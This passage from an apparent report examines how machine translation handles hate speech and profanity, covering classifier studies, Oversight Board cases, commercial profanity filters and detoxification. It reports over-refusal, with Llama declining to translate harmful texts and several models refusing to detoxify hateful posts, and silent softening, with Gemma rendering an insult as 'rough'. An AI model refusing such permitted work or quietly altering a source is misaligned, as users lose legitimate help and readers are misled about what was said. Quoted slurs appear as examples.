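| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
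| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Hebrew and five Indian languages | 0.38 to 0.46 | – | 0.44 to 0.49 |

The last row makes the main result less clear. Four of translation's 13 wins were in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where both approaches did worse than guessing. A platform gains nothing by moving from 0.42 to 0.45. All five Indian languages came from the same dataset, which suggests a problem with the data or a mismatch in what counts as abuse. If the labels were somehow reversed, classifiers reading the original text would score higher in four of those five languages. That is speculation, but the scores are too odd to count as evidence for translation.

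Of the ten languages where the comparison produced scores above 0.5, translation gave better results in nine, some by a large margin. In Arabic, a classifier run on the original text did slightly better.

The researchers chose the best pipeline for each language after seeing the results, which favoured translation because it offered more pipelines to choose from. For Thai, five translation systems and four classifiers that support English make 20 combinations, whereas only one ready-made classifier could process Thai directly. When the researchers used the same classifier for translated and original text, translation still performed better in 12 of 16 languages.

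Translation loses most of its advantage when labelled data is available in the right language. It scored higher than classifiers trained on similar data in three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish), and the German and Turkish margins were only 0.01 and 0.02. The Amharic score of 0.99 is surprisingly high, since Amharic had the least web text of the 17 languages and the translations came from a small Llama model. That result needs to be confirmed on other data before anyone relies on it.

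Translation helped more in languages with more web text and in languages that the systems translated better. These two factors tend to go together, so the study can't show how much each matters. NLLB-200 was more sensitive to both than the language models were. The researchers warn that relying on translation could widen the gap between well-resourced languages and the rest. The languages with the least labelled data most need translate-then-classify, but they also tend to have the weakest translation.

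The study also asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each text was toxic. In six of seven low-resource languages, Llama was more accurate when it translated the text into English first. A conventional English classifier did even better in six of the seven. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so this result may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

None of the classifiers had trained on translations, and the researchers expect such training would help. A classifier trained on machine translations labeled by people who had read the originals could learn which mild English phrases tend to replace abuse in a particular language. It could not identify abusive posts whose translations were identical to harmless ones.

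### Refusals by Llama, and what fine-tuning changed

In Meta's study *Translate, then Detect*, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate harmful texts. The refusal rate was highest for Thai, which the study plots on a scale up to 20%. It plots eight languages, including Hindi, Spanish and German, on a scale up to 5%, and the other eight, including Arabic, Amharic and Tamil, on a scale up to 0.3%. The texts came from different datasets with different kinds of abuse, so these differences don't show that the language itself affects how often Llama refuses.

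Fine-tuning the model on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in every language. The researchers counted an output as a refusal only if another model, Minos, gave a probability above 95% that it was one.

People checked some of the results by hand. For each dataset, they sampled up to 5% of the outputs that Minos had flagged, with a minimum of ten, and the paper reports results for five languages:

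| Language | Flagged outputs that really were refusals | Fine-tuned model's outputs that were translations |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 100% | 100% |
| German | 100% | 100% |
| Malayalam | 75% | 100% |
| Ukrainian | 70% | 100% |
| Arabic | 40% | 100% |

The paper describes the detector as perfect for Ukrainian and highly accurate for Arabic, but its own figures contradict this. If only 40% of the flagged Arabic outputs were refusals, the already low Arabic refusal rate is probably an overestimate.

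They also conclude that fine-tuning can completely eliminate the refusals in the languages they checked, but the samples are too small to establish that. If a model translates ten out of ten texts, its true refusal rate on such texts could still be as high as about one in four. The check also didn't measure whether the new translations were as strong as the originals. Fine-tuning could replace a refusal with a softened translation, which would count as a success here but still hide the hate from the classifier.

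With the same English classifier, the fine-tuned model produced a higher AUC than the original in 11 of 17 languages, and most of the gains were in well-resourced ones. In low-resource languages, fine-tuning could make detection less accurate. Before fine-tuning, Llama had rarely refused to translate posts in most of those languages, so the platform had few refused posts to recover and could easily lose more through worse translations.

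### The same posts in Urdu and English

A model with a low refusal rate may still label a post and its translation differently. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, tested this with about 4,500 social media posts in Urdu. Most were in Urdu script, and some used Roman letters or mixed Urdu with English. Five language models each labelled the original posts as hate, offensive or normal, translated them into English, and labelled their own translations. The translation prompt included instructions to preserve tone and intensity and not to "soften or sanitise".

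The labels differed in 15.9% to 31.6% of cases:

| Model | Label differed | Flagged only in English | All other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% | 21.7% |

The five models together made more than 22,000 translations and refused only 29 times, and 23 of those refusals came from GPT-4o. Kara-Isitt and colleagues left the refused posts out of the results, though a moderation system would have to handle them.

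The study focuses on posts that a model flagged as hate or offensive in English but passed as normal in Urdu. These made up 2.4% to 9.9% of the total, which supports translating posts before classifying them. A platform that already relies on translation also needs to know about the opposite case, in which a model flags the Urdu post but passes the English version.

Kara-Isitt and colleagues don't give a rate for posts that lost their flag in translation, but their diagram shows visibly more of them for Llama and Qwen, the two small open-weight models, than for the other three. The last column of the table gives an upper limit, because it combines these posts with those that moved between "hate" and "offensive". For GPT-4o, that limit is 15.6% of posts, compared with 2.4% that gained a flag. The true figure is probably lower, but the study gives no reason to assume that translation uncovers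 more hate than it hides.

A change of label in either direction has at least two possible causes:

| Urdu label | English label | If the translation is responsible | If the classification is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hate | It added or strengthened the hate | The model recognises hate better in English |
| Hate | Normal | It softened or lost the hate | The model overreacts to some Urdu words |

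Kara-Isitt and colleagues attribute the posts missed in Urdu to uneven safety behaviour rather than poor comprehension. Their experiment can't establish this because each model both translated and classified the posts. They acknowledge elsewhere that the design can't separate translation quality from label consistency.

A smaller check gives some evidence that the translation affects the labels. For 125 posts, the three larger models also labelled translations by Google Translate and by a small version of NLLB-200. Their labels differed from those they gave the Urdu posts in 9.6% to 14.4% of cases with the models' own translations, 12.0% to 15.2% with Google's and 19.2% to 24.8% with NLLB-200's. Because the posts and classifiers were the same each time, the translations must account for most of the increase with NLLB-200.

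Claude's results also suggest that NLLB-200's weaker translations may have lost some of the hate. With its own translations, Claude changed 12 labels, and 4 of those posts were flagged only in English. With NLLB-200's, it changed 24 labels, but only 2 of those posts were flagged only in English, so the other changes rose from 8 to 22. These figures are small, however, and some of the posts may only have moved from "hate" to "offensive".

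Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The study included English posts as a control, but these had no translation step and scored 0% by construction, so they don't show how often a model's answer would change for identical text.

A model can also give a post and its translation the same label and still be wrong. All five models labelled 1,216 of the original posts, more than a fifth of those in the study, as normal although the datasets' creators had labelled them as hate. Some of the human labels may be wrong, since one of these posts apparently defended a religious minority, but nobody has reviewed the rest.

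A third version of each post would help to separate the causes. Native speakers could write a faithful English translation, and the same classifier could then label all three versions. With invented results for 1,000 hateful posts:

| Version | Posts flagged |
|---|---|
| Original Urdu | 700 |
| Faithful human translation | 800 |
| Machine translation | 720 |

Here the classifier misses 100 posts because it is worse at Urdu than at English, and the machine translation loses 80 posts that a faithful translation would have preserved. Comparing the classifier's results on only the Urdu and the machine translation would show a difference of 20 and hide both problems.

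Earlier studies of South Asian languages, which Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite, also had mixed results. One found that translating into English first worked better than prompting a model in three low-resource languages. Another found that translation didn't help with posts that mix languages, which are common in Pakistan. A platform would need to test both approaches on its own posts before choosing whether to translate them.

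### Insults that only local readers recognise

Singlish borrows freely from Malay, Hokkien Chinese and other languages. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* translated Singlish posts from a collection for training safety software into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Such translations could help developers build classifiers for languages that lack labelled data, but only if posts labelled as harmful remain harmful after translation.

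One Singlish sentence in the study complains about someone who acts like a "buaya" and posts about "ah tiong". "Buaya" is Malay for crocodile and also slang for a womaniser, while "ah tiong" is a derogatory Singaporean term for people from mainland China. One proposed Tamil translation rendered "buaya" literally as a crocodile and approximated the sound of "ah tiong" in Tamil letters. A Tamil reader who didn't know the Singaporean terms would miss both insults. Another version preserved the first insult by using a Tamil insult for a womaniser.

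To teach the model such choices, the researchers built a set of 20 example translations, some harmful and some harmless. Three language models each translated every sentence, and volunteers then reviewed the results in three rounds:

1. They selected any acceptable translations, or wrote their own if none of them captured the meaning and tone.
2. They compared the two most popular machine translations with the versions that people had written, and chose up to two.
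3. They voted for the best one.

In the final sets for Chinese and Tamil, nine of the 20 translations came from a language model. For Malay, only two did, largely because the volunteers preferred colloquial spellings that better conveyed the tone of the Singlish.

GPT-4o mini then translated new sentences using the examples closest in meaning. Its instructions were to analyse the slang and emotional intensity first, preserve rudeness naturally, and not make the text more polite. Native speakers rated 200 of the translations from 1 to 5 for how accurately they conveyed meaning and tone. The average ratings were 4.09 for Malay, 3.83 for Chinese and 2.49 for Tamil. Many Tamil translations were flat or too polite and softened insults, even when the basic meaning was correct.

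The Malay and Chinese ratings were close to those for the chosen examples, which were 4.08 and 4.07. This suggests that a small set of good examples can produce usable translations. But nobody rated translations made without the examples, so the study doesn't show how much they helped. The automatic scores, based on similarity of meaning, barely changed with the number of examples, rising in Chinese from 69.76 with five to 70.23 with 15. These scores may be a poor guide to tone, since GPT-4o mini's Chinese scored higher than the human translations.

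Human reviewers can also soften translations. The volunteers who chose the examples worked for public-sector organisations, and the researchers found that they were stricter about harmful wording in the translations they wrote. A model that copies their choices could learn to tone down insults. The researchers therefore recruited university students, who were more comfortable with slang, for the final ratings. Moderation teams using this method should choose reviewers who know how people insult each other online, and tell them to match the source rather than improve it.

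Sarcasm and dialect cause similar problems in memes. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) reports a "translation penalty" in detecting hateful memes. Bengali captions often lost their sarcasm when translated into English and became harmless statements. Translations from Arabic turned dialect expressions and local political references into neutral phrases, which removed the context a classifier needed.

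The Arabic result suggests that highly rated translations don't always keep hate recognisable. Two native speakers rated the quality of a sample of 50 of the English translations at an average of 3.75 on a four-level scale.

### Hate that moderators could not read

Human moderators also depend on translation, and some have had to work without it. One Burmese post called for killing every "kalar" (a slur for the Rohingya) in Myanmar, but Facebook translated it as a remark about a rainbow. An English speaker who used the translation button had no reason to report it. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) found the post still online a year after it went up.

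Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation doesn't prove that its moderation software made the same mistake. The detection system also had difficulty with Burmese, partly because of how the fonts appeared on screen. Reuters and a human rights centre at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims in Myanmar.

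Facebook also had few people who could read such posts. According to Reuters, it had only two reviewers who spoke Burmese in early 2015, and before that most people reviewing content from Myanmar spoke English. A former worker at its site in Manila recalled that when reviewers couldn't read hate speech, they would say, "I don't know the language". Later in 2015, about four Burmese speakers reviewed posts from a country with 7.3 million active users. Even a rough translation might have helped reviewers catch some threats, but the rainbow example shows how badly one could fail.

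TikTok moderators describe similar gaps. In Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling* (2026), Khalid, a moderator in London, recalls that until TikTok hired native speakers, Portuguese colleagues with little or no knowledge of his language used translation tools to moderate it. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) describes an Amharic speaker in Kenya whose queue contained videos in Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages. He usually left a video up if it looked harmless and nobody had reported it. These individual accounts can't show how common the practice is, but they suggest that for some moderators, the realistic alternative to a poor translation is guessing.

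Facebook has also had English-speaking reviewers moderate posts in other languages by reading translations, according to a leaked company document cited in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*. The paper also reports a study in which Mandarin speakers saw posts and English speakers saw translations of them. The two groups differed significantly over what a platform should permit. Mistranslation could explain this, but so could different views about acceptable speech, which a perfect translation wouldn't remove.

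### Innocent posts that moderators removed

The best-documented wrongful removals appear in the decisions of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content moderation. In April 2021, a Facebook user in Myanmar proposed ways to cut off funding to the military after its coup. The post used a Burmese phrase that Facebook translated as "fucking Chinese", and four reviewers agreed that the post broke its hate speech rules.

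The Oversight Board reversed the decision. The Burmese word "ta-yote" can mean either China or Chinese people, and both of the Board's translators said it meant the state in this post. The rest of the sentence was about Chinese policy in Hong Kong. Half a million people had viewed the post, and none had reported it.

Facebook's translation kept the user's profanity but changed its target from a government to a people, which turned permitted political abuse into apparent hate speech. A test that counts swear words in the source and the translation would have missed the error. The Board's summary doesn't establish that the reviewers relied on the English, so they may have misread the Burmese themselves. The Board recommended that Facebook make its internal rules available in the language in which moderators review posts.

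In another case from Myanmar, a user compared Muslims' reactions to events in France and China, and Facebook removed the post for saying that something was wrong with Muslims "psychologically". The Oversight Board's translators suggested that the post instead said certain "male Muslims have something wrong in their mindset", and they did not consider the terms derogatory. The Board restored the post in January 2021. The new translation was milder and narrower but still insulting, and the Board also relied on the context, so a better translation alone might not have been enough to restore the post.

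Translating a slogan literally can make it look like a threat. In July 2022, a Facebook user posted a cartoon with the Persian phrase "marg bar Khamenei", about Iran's supreme leader at the time. It literally means "death to Khamenei", but protesters often use it to mean "down with Khamenei". The Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of the post and recommended allowing the slogan during protests in Iran. If a classifier received only the literal English, flagging it would be reasonable. But always translating the phrase as "down with" would hide a real threat if someone meant it as one.

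A fixed definition can cause the same kind of mistake as a bad translation. In January 2024, Meta added "tugeges" to its list of banned slurs for Swahili-speaking markets and defined it as "retarded Kikuyu". The Kikuyu are Kenya's largest ethnic group. A year later, a Facebook user in Kenya dismissed a politician's statement as meant for "tugeges". Meta's software removed the comment and put a strike on the user's account, and a human reviewer upheld the decision.

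According to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, many Kenyans use "tugeges", from a Kikuyu verb meaning to stare in puzzlement, to criticise blind political loyalty, regardless of ethnicity. Meta took the word off its slur list after the Board asked questions, and in July 2025 it restored a comment it had removed for using the word, five months after the user posted it. Machine translation didn't cause the comment's removal, but a system that always translated "tugeges" according to Meta's definition would have made the same error in every post that used the word.

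These cases can't show how often mistranslation leads to wrong decisions, because the Oversight Board hears only a small selection of appeals. Meta could produce better figures, and the Board has asked it to publish its accuracy audit results in a form that allows comparison between languages. In 2026, the Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* noted that Meta had launched a new system for measuring accuracy but had not yet shared any data from it.

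Meta also now relies more on user reports, and less on automatic detection, to find hateful conduct. Finding it could therefore depend less on translation, since people who report a post can usually read it. But a moderator who doesn't know the language will still need a translation to decide whether the report is right.

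## When a softened translation is legitimate

A content moderator needs a faithful translation because they have to judge what someone wrote. A tourist reading hotel reviews doesn't have that job and may prefer not to see the swearing. Softening the reviews could be kind or deceptive, depending on who asked for it and whether the tourist can tell the translation has been softened.

### Arguments for softening

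Many readers of translated abuse never chose to see it, because some apps translate comments automatically. The Italian study of reported slurs suggests that a slur can offend even when the reader knows that someone else wrote it. If the comment is a rant about parking, replacing the slur with a neutral word spares readers some pain, and they lose little useful information.

But people who read the comment in its original language get no such protection. If software cleans up only the foreign comments, readers of the translation will think the discussion is friendlier than it is. Some of them may belong to the group the slur insults, and they have the most reason to know what the writer thinks of them. Softening can still be justified despite this objection, but it is better as a setting that readers can switch on than as a default they don't know about.

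Translation can also spread hate. A hateful post in a language with few speakers reaches few people until software translates it for everyone else, without any effort from the writer. Softening the translation is a poor remedy, though. If the software replaces the slur in a call to drive a minority out of town with the group's ordinary name, the post still calls for driving them out, but in wording that is easier to share and harder to recognise as hate. A platform that doesn't want to spread the post can remove it or openly decline to translate it.

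Some settings, such as a children's game or an office newsletter, call for milder language. Human translators often adapt to their audience, as NHK did when it used "filthy countries", and the person responsible for the setting can reasonably ask software to do the same. But the request shouldn't cover everything in that setting. If an employee reports a colleague's abusive messages, the personnel department needs to read what the colleague wrote.

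### Arguments for fidelity

A person who receives a threat has to decide whether to call the police, and a softened translation could lead to the wrong decision. Supporters of softening can answer that a warning is enough, and someone who gets hundreds of abusive messages a day may well prefer "this message threatens you" to a full translation of each one. But the software has to recognise the threat first, and classifiers can miss one made up of harmless words. A warning therefore shouldn't replace a faithful translation, though it can safely come before one.

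Courts and journalists need the speaker's own words, which is why court interpreters must keep obscenities. Such users are a small minority, but expecting them to ask for a faithful version works only if they know that an insult is missing.

Speakers should also answer for what they said. If a politician calls refugees vermin and the translation says "unwelcome", foreign readers can't hold the politician to account. The best argument for softening is that machine translation makes mistakes in both directions, and a mild default errs in the speaker's favour. A milder translation might have kept the Palestinian construction worker from being arrested when his "good morning" was mistranslated, but an accurate one would have protected him without hiding anyone else's threats.

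The main reason to soften a translation is to spare readers language they would rather not see, but they could then lose some of the meaning without noticing, which is the main reason to stay faithful to the source. That risk is much smaller when readers ask for a milder translation and can tell where it differs from the source.

### Who chose the softer version, and who knows

| Who chose it | Example | Who knows |
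|---|---|---|
| The reader | A user asks for a translation without the swearing | The reader |
| The writer | A user asks for a polite translation of an angry email before sending it | The writer |
| The organisation running an app | A games company masks swear words in its chat | The company, and players who see the masks |
| The translation provider | DeepL Voice masks profanity in captions | The provider, and readers who see the asterisks |
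| Nobody in particular | Gemma turns "casse couille" into "rough" | Usually nobody |

Softening the email in the second row is legitimate even though the recipient doesn't know about it, because writers may tone down their own emails in any language before sending them. It isn't legitimate once the email has been sent and the recipient asks for a translation, because the recipient wants to know what it says.

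Readers can know that a translation has been softened without having chosen it. According to DeepL, profanity masking in its speech translation product is always on, and neither users nor administrators can turn it off. Readers can at least see the masking. Softening is hardest to defend when no one decided that the milder wording suited the reader and no one can correct it.

### Three requests

A woman pastes a threatening message from a former partner into a translation system: "Je sais où tu habites, salope. Tu vas le payer." A faithful translation is "I know where you live, bitch. You're going to pay for this." Masking the insult would leave the threat intact, and she might prefer that. Softening the message to "I know where you live, and I'm very upset with you" would be dangerous because it hides the threat. A refusal would also be dangerous if she had no other way to read the message.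 The system could offer a warning first, in case she would rather have a friend or lawyer read it, but she should get the faithful version unless she asks for something milder.

In a comment feed for children, a player writes in French that the final opponent in a game is "putain de dur", or "fucking hard". There is a strong case for translating this as "really hard", because the swear word only adds emphasis, the company running the feed chose to soften swearing, and a child loses nothing useful. But softening would be wrong for "Nobody likes you. Go and die." A softened version would still be bullying, and it might slip past the company's moderators. The company should hide that comment from children and give its moderators a faithful translation.

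A reporter who asks for a translation of a politician's obscene remark needs the faithful version, even if the newspaper prints asterisks or calls the remark "an obscenity", because deciding what to print is the editor's job. A softened translation inside quotation marks would misquote the politician. A paraphrase such as "filthy countries" is easier to defend outside quotation marks, if the report makes clear that it is a paraphrase.

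### Profanity settings in Microsoft Translator and Amazon Translate

Commercial services give some of these choices to developers who build translation into an app or website. Microsoft's *Profanity filtering* illustrates its options with a Spanish sentence about a car but leaves the swear word blank, so the table below fills it in with "mierda". The Amazon rows apply Amazon's rules to the same sentence, assuming that both services recognise "shitty" as profanity.

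| Setting | Output for "Qué coche de mierda" | What the reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: no action (default) | `What a shitty car` | The swear word |
| Microsoft: marked with asterisks | `What a *** car` | That a word is hidden |
| Microsoft: marked with tags | `What a <profanity>shitty</profanity> car` | Whatever the app does with the tags |
| Microsoft: deleted | `What a car` | No sign of a change |
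| Amazon: no setting | Usually clean wording, perhaps `What a lousy car` | No sign of a change |
| Amazon: masked | `What a ?$#@$ car` | That a word is hidden |

Microsoft's deletion option changes the meaning most in this example. "What a car" sounds like praise, so removing one word reverses the speaker's opinion. The tags are more useful than they look, because they give the app both the word and its position, so it can let each reader decide whether to see the word.

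Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Translate announces profanity masking* (2021) states that the service chooses clean words by default and that masking is for profanity that still appears. A later tutorial, *Apply profanity masking in Amazon Translate*, says that it "typically" does so. Neither explains how the service chooses clean words. A developer who leaves masking off may assume that the service translates swearing faithfully, although Amazon says that it usually doesn't. Microsoft says that its service keeps profanity in most cases, but warns that its strength can rise or fall because cultures differ about what counts as profane.

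The Amazon mask replaces every hidden word or phrase with the same five characters, so a racial slur and a mild obscenity look identical. According to AWS's *Amazon Translate Developer Guide*, the software matches words literally and ignores context. If "jerk" were on its list, "jerk chicken" would become `?$#@$ chicken`. The software looks for profanity in the output, so it could also mask an obscenity that the translation model had introduced. If Facebook had used such a mask in 2020, readers might have seen "Mr `?$#@$`" and blamed the Burmese writer for the insult.

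Masking isn't available for translations into Bengali, Hindi, Malayalam, Punjabi, Sinhala or Vietnamese. If a job with several output languages includes one of these, it masks nothing in any of its translations, according to AWS's *TranslationSettings*. A company that translated a batch of children's comments into French, Spanish and Vietnamese could therefore publish swear words in all three. For a single real-time translation, the service reports to the developer that it applied the mask, but readers see only the symbols.

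Amazon's settings appear stable. AWS's *Document history for Amazon Translate* lists profanity masking as a new feature in November 2021 and records no later change to it. Microsoft's service has changed more. *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026) lets developers choose between a dedicated translation model and a language model, and set the tone if they choose the language model. Requesting a formal tone could soften an insult, even if nobody thinks of that setting as a profanity filter. The announcement doesn't mention the profanity options, and Microsoft advises developers who switch to retest everything.

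### Detoxification as a translation task

*Detoxification* rewrites a toxic text to remove the toxicity while keeping the meaning, rather than just masking words. It can be combined with translation, so the French "Ferme-la, espèce d'idiot" might become "Please be quiet" in English.

Training a model to soften text as it translates requires toxic sources paired with clean translations. Most available pairs are in a single language. In ParaDetox, for example, people rewrote toxic English sentences. According to *LLM in the Loop* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025), Dementieva and colleagues extended that dataset to several languages in 2024. A developer could translate the clean half of each French pair into English and match it with the toxic French half. Alternatively, a system could translate the insult faithfully and then soften the English, which needs no cross-language pairs and keeps the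 faithful version available.

Yuan and colleagues worked only in English, but their method shows how developers can create and score the data. GPT-4o mini rewrote each toxic sentence, then judged whether the rewrite kept the meaning and whether it was still toxic. The researchers trained one model on these rewrites and another on the human ones, and compared the results:

| Measure | Trained on human rewrites | Trained on GPT-4o mini's rewrites |
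|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that a classifier considers non-toxic | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Similarity of meaning to the original | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Share of outputs that a classifier considers fluent | 0.71 | 0.91 |

They call the two models comparable overall. That seems generous for translation, because the second model gained its fluency by losing much of the meaning. Meaning is also harder to check than toxicity. GPT-4o mini's judgments agreed only moderately with an automatic measure of meaning (kappa 0.55) and somewhat better with a toxicity classifier (0.72).

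The similarity score compares embeddings from an encoder called LaBSE, which covers many languages, so the same measure could compare a French source with an English output. A developer would still have to combine it with the toxicity score. These invented scores show why the order of the arithmetic matters:

| Output for "Ferme-la, espèce d'idiot" | Non-toxic | Meaning kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
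| "Shut up, you idiot." | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "Please be quiet." | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "Have a nice day." | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Two of the three outputs are useless, yet the separate averages look fairly good. Multiplying those averages gives 0.40. Multiplying the scores for each sentence and then averaging gives 0.28, because one output's good toxicity score can no longer offset another's lost meaning.

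Removing toxicity can conflict with preserving meaning, since contempt is part of what an insult means. Softening "putain de dur" ("fucking hard") loses little of the meaning, but removing the threat from "I know where you live" changes the message. The human annotators for ParaDetox also found some texts they could not rewrite without either keeping the toxicity or losing the meaning.

Models may also refuse to soften hate speech. GPT-4o mini failed to rewrite 4,103 of 11,905 hateful posts on the first attempt. A second prompt with more detailed instructions produced clean versions of 474 of them, leaving about 30% of all the posts without one. In January 2026, *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* reported refusal rates of about 3% to 32% for nine models, depending on the model and the collection of English posts. The prompt asked only for a detoxified text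 with the same meaning. The researchers counted a rewrite with added moral advice as a refusal, so some refusals may have contained a usable text. The models are old and mostly small by late 2026 standards.

Concern about producing abuse can't justify these refusals, because the user asked for a text without abuse. They also mean that a children's site that relies on softening needs a fallback for comments the model won't rewrite. Hiding those comments is safer than showing the originals.

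### OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules

OpenAI's rules have been relatively permissive about text that a user supplies. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the February 2025 Model Spec, models may transform restricted content, such as hazardous information and sensitive personal data. The summary lists transformations as prohibited only for sexual content involving minors. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer partial answer.

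OpenAI reorganised the document on October 29, 2026, around five values, including minimising harm. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes as understanding what people intend and value instead of simply following instructions literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises the published list of changes and mentions none about transforming a user's text, which is weak evidence that the earlier permission survives.

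Several of the new examples are relevant to softening, although none is about translation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may mention that possibility, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. Applied to translation, this would allow the model to offer a more polite version but not to supply one unasked. In another example, it is a mistake to slant political news silently because a user once mentioned supporting a party.

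Infobae describes a third example, in which the model may compare job offers using priorities the user mentioned earlier, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. A model that assumes a reader wants milder language could likewise say so. OpenAI's models may not always do this, since the company acknowledges that they don't yet fully reflect the document.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults, avoid deceptive actions, and give help that isn't "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt". These passages are about help in general, but together they count against softening a message and presenting the result as a faithful translation. Under them, Claude can still soften a translation when a user asks, or when a company using Claude has a good reason to want milder text.

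Anthropic concedes that judgment is less predictable than rules, and a user who can't read the source can't check how Claude used its judgment. Anthropic also issues more specific guidelines on particular subjects, and Claude's constitution covers only general-access models, so a specialised model might translate the same insult differently.

### Three ways to disclose softening

Suppose the woman who received the threat has asked not to see vulgar insults. An app could tell her about the missing word in any of these ways:

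| Form of disclosure | What she sees |
|---|---|
| Marked mask | "I know where you live, \*\*\*. You're going to pay for this." |
| Translator's note | "I know where you live. You're going to pay for this." Below it: "The sender also uses a vulgar insult for a woman." |
| Mild version with the faithful one available | "I know where you live. You're going to pay for this." Below it: "One insult removed. Show exact wording." |

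Masking a word with asterisks takes no extra space, so it suits captions and chat. The asterisks show where the word was but not what kind of word it was. In an English-to-German sample from Microsoft's *Specify translation options*, they replace a swear word used only to emphasize "great". Readers may also wonder who added the asterisks, because people often disguise their own swearing. DeepL warns that its asterisks sometimes cover a name or technical term that the software misheard, and that in Japanese, Chinese and Thai they can cover neighbouring words too. A short label such as "masked by the app" would at least stop readers from attributing the asterisks to the speaker.

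A translator's note can explain who an insult targets and how strong it is, which makes it the best choice for a word like "negrito". But notes are slow to read and too long for most captions. They also need to be clearly separate from the translation, or readers may attribute the software's comment to the speaker.

The third form is the best default for a general translation app that offers softening, because a reader can avoid the insult now and retrieve it later for the police. The label has to indicate what is missing. A reader who sees only "Some wording changed" would have little reason to look, especially if the software had softened the threat itself. On a children's site, only moderators and perhaps parents should be able to open the faithful version.

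All three forms require the software to record what it changed. If a model softens text by default, as Gemma did, the app has no record of the changes and can't mask, explain or reveal the original wording. An app can reduce that risk by asking for a faithful translation first and making the mild version from it. It can send the faithful text to any toxicity classifier, so that a reader's preference for milder language doesn't hide a threat from the moderators.
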